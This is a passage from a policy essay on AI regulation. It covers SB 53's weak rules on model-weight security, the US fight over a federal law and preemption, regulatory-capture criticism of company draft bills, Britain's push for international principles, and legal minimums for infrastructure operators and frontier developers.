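That trust limits what SB 53 does for security. As signed in 2025, it requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it secures unreleased model weights, and then to follow the framework, but it does not specify how good the security must be. It also requires a developer to report the theft of model weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that lost its best model to a foreign state might have no duty under SB 53 to report it.

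Such laws largely exempt small companies. Their main provisions apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, though startups dispute that this frees them from extra work. A revenue threshold is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger. A well-funded newcomer could train a model worth stealing before it had many customers, and it would probably have less security experience than an established laboratory.

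Critics of state laws object that companies will have to follow too many different rules. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal law to replace the state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". That could become true if dozens of states legislate. With three similar laws, the burden is modest, since a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

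### The fight over a federal law

A single federal law does not seem close. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's increasingly urgent warnings in September were running into "political intransigence in Washington". When the companies signed the Joint Commitment two weeks later, Amodei called it only "a start", but Basu reports that the president's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled.

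The Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Senate leaders have promised to prioritize AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed, and that a veto-proof majority was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that Republicans would cooperate.

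In November, Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
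- Developers would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days before letting a new model help with research on improving later ones. Amodei wants every company to wait at least four times as long, but only for much more capable models. Competition could explain part of the difference, since a company that waits alone loses time to its rivals.

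As Stanton describes them, none of the five principles sets a minimum for protecting model weights. Amodei calls for strong security around weights and algorithmic secrets, but mainly to keep China from catching up. A government tester could still ask how well a company protects its model, and the power to block a training run would give the company some reason to take the question seriously.

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The phrase means that an industry has gained control of the rules that should restrain it. Large companies can hire lawyers and evaluators and endure months of waiting more easily than small ones, so strict rules could protect them from competition.

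Some evidence suggests that companies' proposals favour their own interests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework explained its override of state laws (preemption) much more fully than how risks would be measured or who would assess them. OpenAI would thus get relief from state laws before the institutions meant to replace them existed.

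Anthropic faced similar criticism in October, when Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argued that Anthropic's draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to revise the draft.

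Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft only put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that lawmakers will treat a company's draft as what it is asking for. In its published position, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says a federal law should override state laws only on the specific safety matters the federal law covers. Even that limited override could remove useful state duties if the federal version were weaker.

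The charge of regulatory capture is less convincing against Amodei's November outline, because the outline would let the government stop Anthropic from training or using its own models. Sacks's preferred alternative, in which companies police themselves, would also leave them with more control than any of these bills would. But the risk of capture is real enough that lawmakers should not let developers choose the tests or pay evaluators who depend on them for future work.

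Under ARI's blueprint, developers would report confidentially to the government every quarter on how far they had automated their AI research, and would report major changes within four business days. The same system could easily cover the security of model weights, and officials would then not have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

### Britain puts principles first

The British government promised binding requirements for frontier developers in January 2025, but these have still not become law. The government argued then that the requirements would help developers too, by reducing "current regulatory uncertainty".

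Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants international principles before a domestic bill, although a parliamentary committee called in September for a bill.

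Burnham's order, with talks before a bill, has some logic because most leading laboratories are in the United States or China, and a British law could not cover everything they do there. A G20 agreement would include both countries. But the American government did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, although it committed its signatories to little, so the government may not accept independent checks either. Britain could also write its bill during the talks. It passed its law on connected devices without waiting for a treaty, and foreign manufacturers had to meet the rules to sell in Britain.

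### Ordinary organisations

A shop with a customer-service chatbot may lose money, data and customers if somebody hijacks it. If the hijacking would cause losses of 30 and the shop would bear 25 of them, a well-informed owner would pay 10 for protection even without a code. The usual problem is that the owner does not know about the risk or how to reduce it, and a clear voluntary code can help with that.

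Few owners seem to be looking for such a code. Lloyd said that only 21% of organisations think about cyber security when they buy software. To show what voluntary measures can achieve, Lloyd said that holders of the Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on cyber insurance. Companies that choose to get a certificate are probably more careful anyway, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference.

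Making all thirteen principles of the UK Code compulsory would be a heavy burden for small businesses, many of which still lack an incident plan or basic staff training. Compulsory rules would be better aimed at the companies that sell AI systems to them. As with connected devices, a law could require a few simple things, such as giving researchers a way to report flaws and stating how long a product will get security updates. Large buyers could ask for the remaining principles in their contracts. The National Health Service already uses the government's software security code, which should make its suppliers take that code more seriously.

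### Operators of critical infrastructure

An operator of an essential service can do far more harm to others than to itself. Lloyd described a ransomware attack on a software supplier that serves airports across Europe. Flights were late, staff had to work with pen and paper, and thousands of travellers were stranded, although nobody had attacked an airport directly. The supplier's own losses were probably a small part of the total.

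A code based on each company's own tolerance for risk doesn't solve this problem. A regulator can solve part of it by setting the result that an operator must achieve. The water company, for instance, might have to show that it can keep supplying safe water when its AI system fails or gives wrong answers. The company could then choose its own method, and following EN 304 223 could be one accepted way to show that it had secured the AI system itself.

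The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could give British regulators a stronger basis for such rules, but enforcement is not expected before 2028. Until then, regulators can still ask operators where they use AI and what happens when it fails.

A law would not by itself give a small water company the expertise to test a language model. Regulators could reduce the burden by assessing a widely used system once, instead of asking every operator to do it. They should also place duties on suppliers, since an operator can't plan for changes that its supplier doesn't disclose.

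### Frontier developers

The arguments against voluntary codes are strongest where the risks are high. Much of the harm would fall on strangers, the companies are racing each other, and a single developer with weak security could let someone steal a model that others had spent heavily to protect. Published scores for the security of model weights are poor, even for companies that promised to do better. Voluntary codes remain useful for developing new methods, but the law should set a minimum standard.

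The main objection to a legal minimum is that nobody knows exactly what it should be. RAND's experts disagreed about how to stop states from stealing weights, and a law that required particular hardware could soon be out of date. But the experts largely accepted the measures against ordinary professional hackers, including outside security reviews and a ban on keeping weights on personal devices. A law could begin with those measures, require developers to report any theft of weights, and let a regulator update the technical details. It would have to exempt models whose weights the developer publishes, unless lawmakers wanted to ban open models.

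A small group of companies would bear the cost of the law, and all of them can afford a security team. The law would also help the careful ones, because a developer that spends heavily on security would no longer have to worry about rivals saving money by doing less.

Protection against foreign intelligence services is harder to require by law. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states, so a legal duty to do so would only encourage companies to exaggerate their security. A regulator could instead have the power to delay a model until its developer can protect it, so that a delay like Anthropic's this winter would not depend on the company's own judgement.
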